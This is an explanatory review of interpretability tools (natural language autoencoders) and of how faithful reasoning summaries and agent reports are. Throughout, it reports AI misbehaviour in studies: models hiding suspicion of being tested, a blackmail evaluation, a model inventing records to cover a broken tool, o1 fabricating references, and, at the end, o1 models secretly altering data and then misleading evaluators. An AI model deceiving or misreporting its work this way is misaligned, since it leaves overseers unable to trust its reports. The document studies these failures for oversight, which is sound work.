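Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes in advance. After reading a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, the model already represents "rabbit" as a candidate for the end of the next line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same line to Claude Opus 4.6 and used the verbaliser to describe the activation at the line break. The description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit.

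To test whether this described something the model was using, they edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into two activations. The researchers subtracted one from the other to get Δ, the direction in which the edit moved the activation. They then pushed the model's own activation that way at the line break:

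h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the push. Once the push was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house".

The method succeeded only about half the time. Some of the other completions were odd, such as one that described the hunger as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. So the description captured something that affects the rhyme, but the edit didn't give Opus 4.6 a coherent new plan.

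The word "mouse" appeared in the edited text, so the push may just have made the model more likely to write about mice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of an activation in the prompt and pushed the model to match. It gave odd numbers more often than after a random push, though the edit hadn't named odd numbers as the ones to choose. However, small changes to the prompt could alter the model's behaviour here, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the result on Anthropic's public service.

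### Uses in model audits

Anthropic has used the method to examine models before releasing them. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker before any plausible clue appeared in the prompt. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found a set of prompts that somebody had translated into English without translating the responses.

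In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool and then relied on that figure. A graph of how features influenced one another, like the one for 36 + 59, supported this account.

The researchers also looked for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. They took 50 random positions from each of Opus 4.6's responses and flagged a transcript if the description of any position referred to an evaluation. They flagged two of 50 sampled ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. They flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested.

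Descriptions that don't mention suspicion of being tested are weak evidence that the model has none. On a test of whether it would resort to blackmail, the model voiced this suspicion more often than the descriptions indicated it. The descriptions covered only 50 positions in each response, a small part of its thousands of words. Even at positions next to the model's statement that it might be in a test, the descriptions showed no sign of the suspicion.

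Describing every position in a long transcript takes too much computation, because the verbaliser writes up to about 500 tokens, or pieces of text, for each activation. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used 4.7 million descriptions to test which positions are worth describing. On three of their four datasets, describing only 5 per cent of positions, chosen from the layout of the conversation, preserved about 96 per cent of the success of describing them all. Success meant finding at least one description of the threat they were looking for, such as a hidden instruction in a document. An auditor who doesn't know which threat to look for may do worse.

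### False details

The descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call these *confabulations*. In one case, the text was about Korean historical records, and the verbaliser named a chronicle that the text didn't mention.

The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into separate claims and check each one against the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and most false claims were related to the subject. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring positions were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for themes and repetition, and give little weight to any single detail.

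They also tested whether the reconstructor could identify the false claims. On average, deleting a true claim from a description made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did. But the difference was noisy, and they concluded that the reconstructor is only a weak check on individual claims. Training didn't reduce the rate of false claims, although the FVE kept rising.

All these checks concern claims about the input, which a person can compare with the text, but a claim that the model "is trying to mislead a grader" can't be checked that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that the verbaliser, as a full language model, could draw its own inferences and describe something the activation doesn't contain.

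### Identifying an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that this weakness comes from the grading method itself. For example, a description might state that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim *identifies* the activation, and the second *characterises* it by describing what it does. If the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the first claim alone, the second could be true, false or missing without changing the score.

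The second part will often change the reconstruction. Even then, the score rewards the description for moving the reconstruction closer to the original activation and never tests whether the claim is true. A false claim whose wording points the reconstructor in a similar direction scores about as well as a true one. Šekrst and Geld think the deletion experiment fits this account. Deleting false claims related to the text did more harm than deleting unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score rewarded closeness in subject.

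A 2026 experiment by Zhang and Turner suggests that training for reconstruction puts only weak pressure on descriptions to be true, although the truth is plausibly the best guide to an activation's broad themes. They trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one of which learned to write implausible claims during its warm start. At the end of training, its FVE was 0.68, against 0.70 for the normal one. A model judged 0.7 per cent of its claims plausible, against 7.6 per cent for the normal one. Nobody has checked how reliable that judge was, and 7.6 per cent is strikingly low for a standard system. Still, two sets of descriptions that differed about tenfold in judged plausibility received almost the same reconstruction score.

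### Matched false rivals

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, October 2026), a single-author draft, tests the objection most directly. It uses *matched false rivals*, fluent false explanations that differ from the true one in a single claim.

Denamganaï used the verbaliser from one publicly released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B to describe an activation from each of 40 conversations. The reconstructor acted as the judge, turning each candidate description into an activation and picking the description whose activation was closest to the real one. This test favours the descriptions, because the judge was trained alongside the verbaliser and can compare its reconstructions with the real activation, which a human reader can't do.

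Each conversation's description first competed against descriptions of activations from eight other conversations. The descriptions won all 320 comparisons. Each then competed against versions of itself in which another model had altered one claim, such as changing a user's question from trademark compliance to copyright. A further model confirmed that each alteration changed the meaning. The original won only 60.2 per cent of these comparisons, averaged over 35 conversations, where guessing would win 50 per cent. The standard error was 6.7 points, and the 95 per cent interval, from 47.1 to 72.8, includes chance. The descriptions may carry some information about which claim is true, but the experiment can't rule out that they carry none.

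The reconstructor's output was already about 22 degrees away from the real activation. A false claim added 0.06 degrees to this error on average, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim true added 1.78, about 30 times as much. A description of a different conversation added almost 24 degrees, which explains the perfect record in the first contest.

Denamganaï also checked whether the judge scored text lower because its partner hadn't written it. An outside model paraphrased the descriptions, and the median paraphrase moved the reconstruction 2.1 per cent of the way to the description of another conversation. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2 per cent. Unfamiliar wording therefore explains little of the poor result against false rivals.

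The experiment is small, and it has a weakness that could make the autoencoder look worse than it is. Denamganaï assumes that the verbaliser's original description is true, but these descriptions contain many false details, so some of the alterations probably replaced one false claim with another. In those cases the original should have no advantage, which would pull the result towards 50 per cent however good the judge was. A better test would use only claims that somebody had first checked against the conversation.

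The activation might also not contain whether the user had asked about trademarks or copyright. It came from a single position near the end of the conversation, and the model may have stored that detail elsewhere. In that case, an accurate description would leave the detail out, and the verbaliser's mistake would be specifying either one.

All the altered claims are about the content of the conversation, so anyone could check them by reading it, though Denamganaï didn't test how well readers would do. The experiment therefore didn't directly test claims that a model is planning or hiding something. Denamganaï argues that if a tool fails on easily checked claims, it has given no evidence that it will succeed on claims about plans or concealment. But the reconstructor might represent intentions more distinctly than small details of a conversation, so the tool could succeed or fail on those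 claims.

A better judge may also be able to use the information. In another experiment, a small trained classifier that read the reconstructor's output ranked original descriptions above superficially altered ones 90 per cent of the time, while the usual comparison of distances did so 53 per cent of the time. Nobody has yet tried this classifier on the false rivals.

### Whether the descriptions come from the activation

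A related criticism is that the verbaliser mostly guesses what the text was about. Anurin (2026) concluded that the publicly released autoencoders largely summarise the input. A summary would be enough to win all 320 of the easy comparisons, because two conversations are usually about different things.

Two studies show that the descriptions depend on more than the text. Torrielli and colleagues used copies of four models that had been further trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The prompts asking for the secret were identical for every copy of the same model, and none contained the word. At positions where the text was the same, descriptions named the copy's own secret word 12 to 25 per cent of the time and a different copy's word at most 2.8 per cent of the time. A verbaliser that relied only on the text would have given the same answers for every copy, so the information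 must have come from the activations.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) had the verbaliser describe activations combined by arithmetic. For an analogy such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", they subtracted the activation for "man" from the one for "king" and added the one for "woman". Across about 30,000 analogies and four models, the verbaliser named the target word in 80 to 87 per cent of descriptions when the activations came from the position of the word itself. It almost never mentioned the subtracted word. No text corresponds to such a combined activation, so the verbaliser had no input text to summarise.

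These experiments make it hard to dismiss the descriptions as guesswork. They don't answer Šekrst and Geld's objection, though, because naming the secret word "moon" identifies what an activation represents but not how the model uses it. A description that named the word but gave a false explanation of why the model was hiding it would also have counted as a success.

### Whether better training helps

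In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested autoencoders for Qwen3-8B, another small open-weight model, on tasks closer to an auditor's work. Mossing also worked on the original method.

In one test, the researchers checked whether the descriptions could reveal information that the model had encoded but couldn't report. They collected blog posts, old books and student essays, and asked for the blogger's age, the book's period or the student's native language. Qwen3-8B usually answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The advantage may be limited to weaker models, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone and had less hidden information to reveal.

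In another test, Qwen3-8B invented a record to cover for a broken tool, and its confident reply gave users no warning of this. Some descriptions of its activations, however, contained phrases such as "mock license records". The researchers judged whether each description indicated that the record was made up, and the false-alarm rate was about 1 per cent on transcripts where nothing was invented.

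They also tried to reduce false claims by adding a short phase at the end of training, in which another model checked each description against the text, rewarding accurate claims and penalising false ones. The descriptions became substantially more accurate, with little loss on most of the other tests. When they applied the same pressure throughout training, the verbaliser learned to be vague. For example, it described an announcement about a Korean language programme as an "academic event or presentation" that probably involved a university.

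This partly answers the criticism about confabulation, since an extra check can favour true claims where reconstruction doesn't. But the checking model was instructed not to reward or penalise claims it couldn't verify, such as claims about the inner state of the model being described. The training therefore had no direct effect on the claims that matter most to an auditor, and greater accuracy about the text could even make readers trust those claims too much.

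A third test is closer to the faithfulness experiments. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct options marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When the model chose the wrong option, they asked again without the mark to see whether it had caused the mistake. A judge then tried to tell from the descriptions which mistakes the mark had caused. Scores improved in the first 100 steps of training, but neither longer training nor any of the researchers' changes to the method clearly improved them further.

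Bazzani and Mossing suspect that the activations contain little information about what the model would have done under other conditions. They cite a 2026 study in which Karvonen and colleagues tested several methods of reading activations, including natural language autoencoders. None was better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to a prompt would alter the model's behaviour. If this holds for larger models, a description can reveal a good deal about what a model is representing and still do little to explain why it gave its answer.

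On two other tests, scores fell as training went on, even though the reconstructions kept improving. One tested for the technique the model had used on a maths problem it had to answer immediately, and the other for the period of a book. A description has limited space, so training can replace details useful to an auditor with details that help the reconstructor more. The system with the highest FVE could therefore be a worse tool for an audit.

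### Intervention as an independent check

Instead of relying on reconstruction, researchers can test a description by changing the internal state and checking whether the model behaves as the description implies. Šekrst and Geld illustrate this with another experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their graph suggested that the model first activated a feature for Texas and then used it to reach the answer, Austin.

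The researchers tested this account by replacing the Texas feature with one for California. If the model goes through Texas, the replacement should change the answer to the capital of California. If the model has simply memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, the replacement should make no difference. After the replacement, the model answered "Sacramento".

Reconstruction scoring couldn't have settled this. Suppose one description of the activation is "the state where Dallas is" and another is "the Lone Star State", a nickname for Texas. Only the first shows how Texas enters the model's reasoning, but both would get the same score if the reconstructor used only the reference to Texas. So would a description that mentioned Texas but included a false claim that the model was thinking about cowboys.

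The Dallas test is only partly independent of the method that produced the explanation. The features belong to the stand-in model the researchers trained to imitate Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the stand-in may divide up the computation differently. But the answer "Sacramento" came from the real model. If the stand-in had badly misrepresented the real model, the change would probably have had a different effect.

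Intervention is also hard to scale, because each graph takes a lot of human work and a model has millions of features. Šekrst and Geld propose using natural language autoencoders to decide what to test, then testing each important claim by the procedure from the rhyme experiment. A researcher would edit the claim, let the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and push the model in the direction of the difference. If editing the claim barely changes the reconstruction, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim, and the researcher should mark it as unverified. They would also print claims about what an activation does separately from claims that identify it, so readers can see which ones the score supports.

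The proposal would catch many unsupported claims, but it's less independent than the Dallas test because the reconstructor turns the claim into the push. It has learned what "mouse" looks like as an activation, and pushing a model towards that could make it write about mice whether or not it had been planning a rhyme. A researcher would need to compare the result with the effects of other edits, including ones based on false rival claims. If a false claim about the activation's role steers the model just as predictably, the true claim's success isn't evidence for it.

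A description of an internal state can pass an intervention test without being right, because other descriptions may predict the same result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of Opus 4.6's internal states mentioned testing more often on evaluations than in ordinary use. These mentions became less frequent when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and more or less frequent when they pushed the model's activations towards or away from the idea of being tested. They conclude that the method can detect when the model suspects a test without saying so. But Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" would have changed in the same way. To tell the two apart, a researcher could use prompts that look artificial but come from real users, such as an exam question pasted in by a student. If the descriptions mentioned being tested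 just as often there, the state would probably represent how the prompt looks rather than a belief that the model is being tested.

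## What a short summary of reasoning leaves out or changes

Unlike an activation, a reasoning trace is readable, so anyone with enough time can compare it with its summary. Every summary leaves things out, so its fidelity should be judged by whether reading the whole trace would change the reader's decision. A summary can therefore be faithful enough for one decision but not for another.

### A village hall and its boiler

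Suppose a village council asks a model whether it would save money by replacing the gas boiler in its hall with a heat pump. The model writes a trace of several thousand words, and a second model cuts this to one page. Eight claims in the trace bear on the hall's heating:

| Claim in the trace | Version in the summary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The hall burned 20,000 kWh of gas last year | The same | Kept |
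| At 6p per kWh, the gas cost £1,200 | The same | Kept |
| The boiler turns 85% of the gas into heat, so the hall needs 17,000 kWh of heat | The same | Kept |
| A heat pump gives 3.4 units of heat per unit of electricity | The same | Kept |
| It would use 5,000 kWh of electricity, costing £1,000 at 20p per kWh | The same | Kept |
| The council would save £200 a year | The same | Kept |
| One nearby hall cut its heating bill by a sixth | Village halls that switch cut their heating bills by a sixth | Altered |
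| An earlier estimate, based on floor area, put the heat needed at 34,000 kWh | Nothing | Omitted |

The trace also has four caveats:

| Caveat in the trace | Version in the summary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The figure of 3.4 is a guess | Nothing | Lost |
| With the hall's small old radiators, it could be 2.5 | Nothing | Lost |
| The 20p price is a fixed deal that ends next spring | "Energy prices may change", in the last line | Weakened |
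| These figures leave out the cost of buying and fitting the pump | The same | Kept |

The summary keeps six of the eight claims, alters one and omits one. Of the four caveats, it keeps one, weakens one and omits two. A checker that tested whether the trace supported each sentence of the summary would probably object only to the sentence about village halls, which matters little. The caveat about radiators could reverse the decision. At 2.5 units of heat per unit of electricity, the pump would use 6,800 kWh and cost £1,360 a year, £160 more than gas. The pump saves money only if it delivers more than about 2.8 units, so a council that had read the trace would have asked someone to look at the radiators first.

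A score such as "six claims out of eight" gives every claim the same weight. To judge how much each omission matters, a grader has to know what decision the summary is for and check whether restoring the missing claim would change it. The omitted estimate of 34,000 kWh doesn't affect whether the pump saves money, since doubling the heat would double both bills. But a contractor choosing the size of the pump would need to know that two estimates differed by a factor of two.

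### Five ways to go wrong

The missing caveat about radiators is an *omission*. Checking the summary sentence by sentence can't reveal an omission, because the summary has no sentence about the missing point. A reader has to go through the source and look for what the summary left out.

An *alteration* changes a claim that the summary keeps. The warning about the fixed deal gave the council a date to plan around, but "energy prices may change" gives no date. Simplification often alters claims in this way. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers found a model's simplified versions easier to understand in 73 of 92 judgements, but the model had replaced some technical terms with general phrases. One was "NP-hard", which places a problem in a precisely defined class that computer scientists believe has no fast exact solution. A phrase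 like "very difficult" loses that meaning.

*Lost doubt* turns a guess into a fact, as with the figure of 3.4. The doubt may already be missing from the text the summariser reads. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that a model usually judged a paper's main result stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section, at least in some fields. A chatbot that can read only the abstract may therefore overstate the result even if it summarises the abstract accurately. The study covered one model and a few journals from one publisher.

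*Lost structure* makes untidy reasoning look like a clean derivation. The council never learns that the model abandoned its first estimate. The summary might also open with the nearby hall, even if the model recalled that hall only after working out the £200. To the council, the two would look like independent lines of evidence that agree, but the model may have picked the hall because it matched the £200. The abandoned attempts and afterthoughts may be the most useful part of a trace for someone checking it for signs of cheating.

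*Overgeneralisation* stretches a claim beyond its evidence, as when a summary turns a claim about one village hall into a claim about village halls in general. It is a type of alteration, but researchers have studied it enough that it deserves its own name.

### Must a short explanation be wrong somewhere?

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that advanced AI systems will make some decisions that have no explanation both completely accurate and understandable, which suggests that some loss is unavoidable. Suppose a lender's neural network weighs 100 facts about each applicant. An explanation with all 100 facts and the network's weights is accurate but useless to the applicant, because it amounts to a copy of the network. An explanation with only the two most important facts is readable, but the other 98 also contributed, and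 the network might have decided differently on those two alone.

Yampolskiy supports the general claim with a counting argument from data compression. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, including the empty one, so no method can give every three-digit string its own shorter code. The same is true at any length, so some data can't be shortened without loss. But the argument doesn't show that this is true of any particular decision, and most data that people care about has patterns that make it easy to shorten.

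Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, applies a similar idea to models. Rao treats a model as a function f that gives an output for each input, and an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates f. The complexity K of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. The *Complexity Gap Theorem* says:

if K(g) < K(f) − c, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x

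Here c is a constant that depends only on the kind of computer used to measure program length. To prove the theorem, suppose g matched f on every input. Then the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) would be at most K(g). This contradicts the assumption that g is simpler.

The theorem is a weaker objection to short explanations than it seems. K(f) is the length of the shortest program that behaves like the model, which may be far shorter than the model itself. A table of all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 is long, but "add the two numbers" reproduces it perfectly. No general procedure can calculate K, so people usually can't use the theorem to determine whether a particular explanation is too short.

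The theorem also compares only outputs. If Claude 3.5 Haiku gets every two-digit sum right, the school method of addition gives the same answers and so has no error in Rao's sense, though it misdescribes how the model adds.

When the theorem does apply, it guarantees only that the explanation is wrong on at least one input. Rao distinguishes *expected error*, the average over the inputs that occur in practice, from *worst-case error*, the largest on any input. Suppose the lender's network approves people whose income is more than three times their repayments, with one exception in every 10,000 applicants. That rule, used as an explanation, has an expected error of 0.01 per cent. A regulator who wants to know roughly whom the lender accepts can rely on it, but it is false for an applicant who meets the rule and is refused.

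Rao also proves that if a model's yes-or-no outputs are random, any explanation shorter than about a sixth of the full table of outputs will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. Rao claims this for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, but that can't be right, because an explanation could list three quarters of the outputs, guess the rest, and be wrong on only about an eighth of inputs. In any case, a trained model has learned regularities, so its behaviour is far from random.

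Explaining one decision is easier than explaining a whole model. Rao points out that an explanation that has to be accurate only near one input can do at least as well there as an equally complex explanation of the whole model. But an explanation can be accurate near one case without being useful. If the lender's score changes gradually, "people almost identical to you get almost the same score" is short and accurate, but it gives the applicant no reason for the score. Rao also claims that explanations can stay nearly this short over wider neighbourhoods, which is doubtful because the proof assumes that a program can return the right value for each part of the neighbourhood without storing those values.

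The council's summary left out an important warning that old radiators could make the pump more expensive to run than gas. A one-page summary can't include everything in a long trace, but this warning takes only one sentence, so lack of space doesn't explain the omission.

### What models tend to lose

Most measurements of these errors come from summaries of scientific papers, so they may not carry over exactly to summaries of reasoning. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, examined 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of abstracts and full articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it did any of three things:

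- made a claim about a whole category without saying how many, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- described a study's results in the present tense, as if they held beyond its participants
- recommended an action.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. The number rose in most of the models' summaries, including when the prompt told the model to avoid inaccuracies:

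| Model | Summaries with a generalised conclusion, simple prompt | The same, prompt asking for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 of 100 | 24 of 100 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model tested this way except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A user who adds "be accurate" to a request may therefore get a worse summary and trust it more.

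Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of medical articles with experts' summaries of the same articles. Their abstract says that the models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalisations, but this wording itself changes the result, which is an odds ratio of 4.85. Odds are not the same as likelihood. If 40 per cent of the experts' summaries had contained a generalisation, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 76 per cent of the models' summaries did, which is less than twice the experts' share.

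The university's publicity changed the study's finding further. According to Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, the models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73 per cent of cases. That figure is the difference between the 93 LLaMA summaries that generalised and the 20 original abstracts that did. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't test whether the model's conclusions were wrong.

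In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, a blog post about the study, Grawitch objects that what counts as a mistake depends on the purpose of the summary. This criticism is fair, because the measure counts a change of tense the same as a new recommendation to prescribe a drug, and someone who asks what a trial means for patients today wants the present tense. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that some generalisations are useful, but argue that a user who asks only for a summary should get the claims in the source. Models most often replaced a quantified claim with one about a whole category, which is more serious than a change of tense because it could mislead a doctor treating a patient unlike those in the trial.

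*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on news, science, European law and other material. People who didn't know who had written each summary ranked the human one above the model's 66 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the model. On a five-point scale, the human summaries led by 0.17 to 0.51 points on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 led on coherence by 0.13 to 0.25. The human summaries were also shorter, so the models left out more of what mattered despite using more words.

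The models' factual errors were most common in claims that required reasoning or synthesis, and summaries of reasoning traces contain many such claims. The study's scores also depended on what the summaries were checked against. Human writers of popular science often add background that the source lacks, so their summaries scored below the models' average when the researchers checked them only against the source. Their scores recovered when the check included outside knowledge. A summary that adds true background can therefore fail a strict test of fidelity and still be more useful to its reader.

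*LLM or Human?* (2026) cites work by Tang and colleagues, who found that models summarising medical evidence sometimes overstated it and sometimes made it sound vaguer than it was.

### When the caveat survives but has no effect

One way to stop summaries from dropping doubts is to use a summariser that keeps the caveats. Hu (2026) tested this in *Silence Is Endorsement* on a chain of AI agents, models that can take actions such as changing passwords or paying invoices. The first agent proposes an action and notes that someone claims to have authorised it, marking the claim as unverified. A second model summarises the note, and a third shortens the summary for storage. A checker then reads the stored version and approves or refuses the action.

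Hu wrote 40 risky actions, such as giving a contractor access to company data, that should go ahead only with verified authorisation. Hu first gave the notes straight to the checkers, skipping the chain. Llama-3.1-8B approved 5 per cent of the risky actions when the note read "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized", and 60 per cent when it read only "this action is authorized". For Qwen2.5-14B, approval rose from 9 to 98 per cent. Some checkers ignored the marker. Qwen2.5-3B approved 4 per cent of the actions when nobody claimed authorisation and 99 per cent when the note had an unverified claim.

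Hu then ran the whole chain with two summarisers. The weaker one kept the wording that marked the claim as unverified in 59 per cent of notes, and the two checkers approved 53 and 58 per cent of the risky actions. The better one kept it in 98 per cent of notes, but the checkers still approved between 42 and 48 per cent. When the same checkers saw the original marked note, they approved between 0 and 4 per cent. There were only 40 actions, so the ten-point drop in approvals with the better summariser could easily be due to chance, but the gap in approvals between the chain and the original note is far too large for that.

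Hu's explanation is that the caveat had been separated from the claim. The better summariser often made the authorisation its main statement and put the doubt at the end: "is authorized and within policy. Verification not available." This includes all the information, but the first sentence sounds settled, and the second could refer to some other check. The council's summary did the same thing when its last line made a general remark about prices instead of mentioning the end of the fixed deal.

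A small test supports this explanation. Hu put the same warning either next to the claim or at the end of the note. One checker approved 57 per cent of actions when the warning was next to the claim and 99 per cent when it was at the end. The other two checkers also approved more actions when the warning was at the end, but the difference was smaller. Each checker saw only four such notes.

The position of the caveat probably explains only part of the effect. In a separate test without the storage step, notes from the better summariser raised approval by only 6 percentage points, so the second shortening probably did much of the damage. When Hu tested the storage model separately, it turned the unverified claim into a plain fact in 60 per cent of its notes. A developer who tested only the summariser would have found it nearly harmless.

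The low approval rates for the original note are also less impressive than they look. The marker made the checkers suspicious of everything without helping them tell good requests from bad ones, and Qwen2.5-14B refused all 16 routine requests that Hu had included for comparison. All the models in the chain were small, with at most 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so larger ones may handle caveats better.

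Naming the source of a claim is no substitute for saying that it is unverified. Qwen2.5-14B approved 16 per cent of the risky actions with the word "unverified", and 87 per cent when Hu replaced it with "requester-reported". Some summaries kept only the attribution, with phrases such as "per planner's authorization".

The measured loss of doubt depended on which model checked the summaries. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each checked 60 summaries and marked 10 to 13 per cent as having lost the doubt in the original reasoning. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, marked 75 per cent.

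Hu also tried telling the summariser to preserve the status of each claim. This removed the problem for two models and reduced it for the Qwen models. Putting the status in a labelled field inside the note had less predictable results. Llama-3.1-8B kept the field in only 10 per cent of its summaries, although it had always kept the status when it was written in ordinary prose. Qwen2.5-7B did much better with the field than with prose. Hu therefore proposes storing the status outside the text that models rewrite, attached to the claim it qualifies, so that the checker can read it directly, but hasn't built such a system.

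## The summaries that users, officials and the public are given

Hu could count the lost caveats because the experiment kept every version of every note. Outside experiments, a reader usually has only the last version. How far to trust it depends on who wrote it, what source they worked from and whether anyone else can compare it with that source.

| Summary | Who writes it | What they write it from | Who can compare them |
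|---|---|---|---|
| A summary of a model's reasoning | A second model, run by the same company | The reasoning trace | The company |
| An AI agent's report on a finished task | The agent | Its own record of the task | Anyone who has reliable logs |
| An outside investigation of an AI incident | Researchers, with AI models doing most of the reading | Messages and transcripts | The investigators and the company that holds the data |
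| A company's announcement of its research | The company's staff | The technical paper and the data behind it | Anyone, for the paper; mostly the company, for the data |
| An explanation that EU data protection law requires | The organisation that made or scored the decision | The procedure it used | A data protection authority or a court |

### Reasoning summaries

When OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, it showed ChatGPT users summaries of the models' reasoning but not the traces themselves. It said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and its plans to monitor the traces. Monitoring is a safety reason for hiding the traces, because if users read them, OpenAI would have an incentive to train its models to write presentable ones, which are less reliable evidence of misbehaviour. Google also shows users summaries of its Gemini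 models' reasoning.

Anthropic at first returned a model's full reasoning to developers, with Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025. With the Claude 4 models, it switched to summaries, though the first few lines stayed more detailed, and developers who needed the full text could ask the sales team. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Thinking*, the text developers receive is "never the raw chain of thought", and no display setting returns it. Of the 19 models listed there, 14 return no reasoning text unless the developer asks for it. Someone using an app built on one of these 14 models therefore sees a summary only if the developer has chosen to request and display it.

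Anthropic says that summaries keep the benefits of reasoning while "preventing misuse", without specifying the misuse. One plausible worry is that a competitor could train its own model on the reasoning traces. Anthropic's reason for leaving the text out completely is speed, since the answer starts to appear sooner if the service doesn't have to send the reasoning first.

Each response to a developer includes the model's full reasoning in encrypted form, which only Anthropic's servers decrypt. The developer sends this copy back with the next message so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. Developers pay for all of the reasoning, even when they receive none of its text, so they can estimate from the bill how much the summary left out, but not what. Asking the model to write out its reasoning in the answer isn't a reliable alternative, because Anthropic may refuse such requests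 on six recent models.

The documentation includes a sample summary for a request to find the largest number that divides both 1,071 and 462. The model returns its answer with five lines of working that use repeated division with remainders to reach 21. A reader can check by hand that the working is valid, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the model first tried another method, made a slip and corrected it, or recognised the answer straight away.

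Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, but its documentation gives no figures to support this. OpenAI has published figures about its summariser that readers could easily mistake for evidence of fidelity. They appear in *system cards*, which report a model's safety tests. For its *o1 System Card*, OpenAI (2024) gave o1-preview a standard set of harmful requests and found that in 0.06 per cent of responses the summary contained forbidden content but the answer didn't. OpenAI also looked for summaries that improperly reproduced training text and found none. It used the same summariser for the full o1 model and relied on these earlier tests.

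In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reports that the summariser scored 0.95 for keeping its text within the content policy. That implies violations in about 5 per cent of cases, far more than the 0.06 per cent in the earlier test, but the figures aren't comparable. The earlier test counted a summary only if the answer was clean, while the later score seems to cover all summaries.

Neither figure measures whether a summary matches its trace. The o1 card describes a case that such tests would miss. A user asked for papers on a technical problem, and the trace suggested that the model knew it couldn't look any up. It supplied references anyway, and OpenAI couldn't find the first one when it searched. Suppose the summary had read "Selecting papers on X-ray optics". It would have broken no content rule and copied no training text, but it would have hidden from the user that the model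 couldn't look up papers.

Training a summariser to avoid forbidden content can also make its summaries less faithful. If a trace describes how to make a poison before the model decides to refuse, a complete summary would break the policy, so the training favours leaving that part out. Most people would want that omission, but OpenAI has still trained the summariser towards a goal other than accuracy, and users can't see when the two conflict.

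OpenAI and Anthropic could easily test how faithful their summaries are, because they have both the full traces and the summaries. They could mark the caveats in a sample of traces and count how many appear in the summaries, much as Hu did. If they have done this, they don't report the result alongside the other figures and claims about their summaries, so users have to trust the companies.

### An agent's report on its own work

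An agent that finishes a task usually tells its user what it did, for example that it found a bug, fixed it and ran the tests. Anthropic is also trying out a setting that hides the reasoning but shows short progress updates between an agent's actions. A separate model writes reasoning summaries, but the agent writes these reports and updates itself, so they can repeat its mistakes or conceal its shortcuts.

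Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, has measured how often models misreport what they did. Its results for two early OpenAI models appear in the o1 system card. Apollo gave each model a goal, told it to pursue the goal strongly, and then let it discover that the goal conflicted with what its developers or users wanted. If the model acted against their wishes, Apollo questioned it about what it had done.

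| What the model did | o1-preview: how often | o1-preview: then misled Apollo | o1: how often | o1: then misled Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly altered data | 26% | 71% | 19% | 99% |
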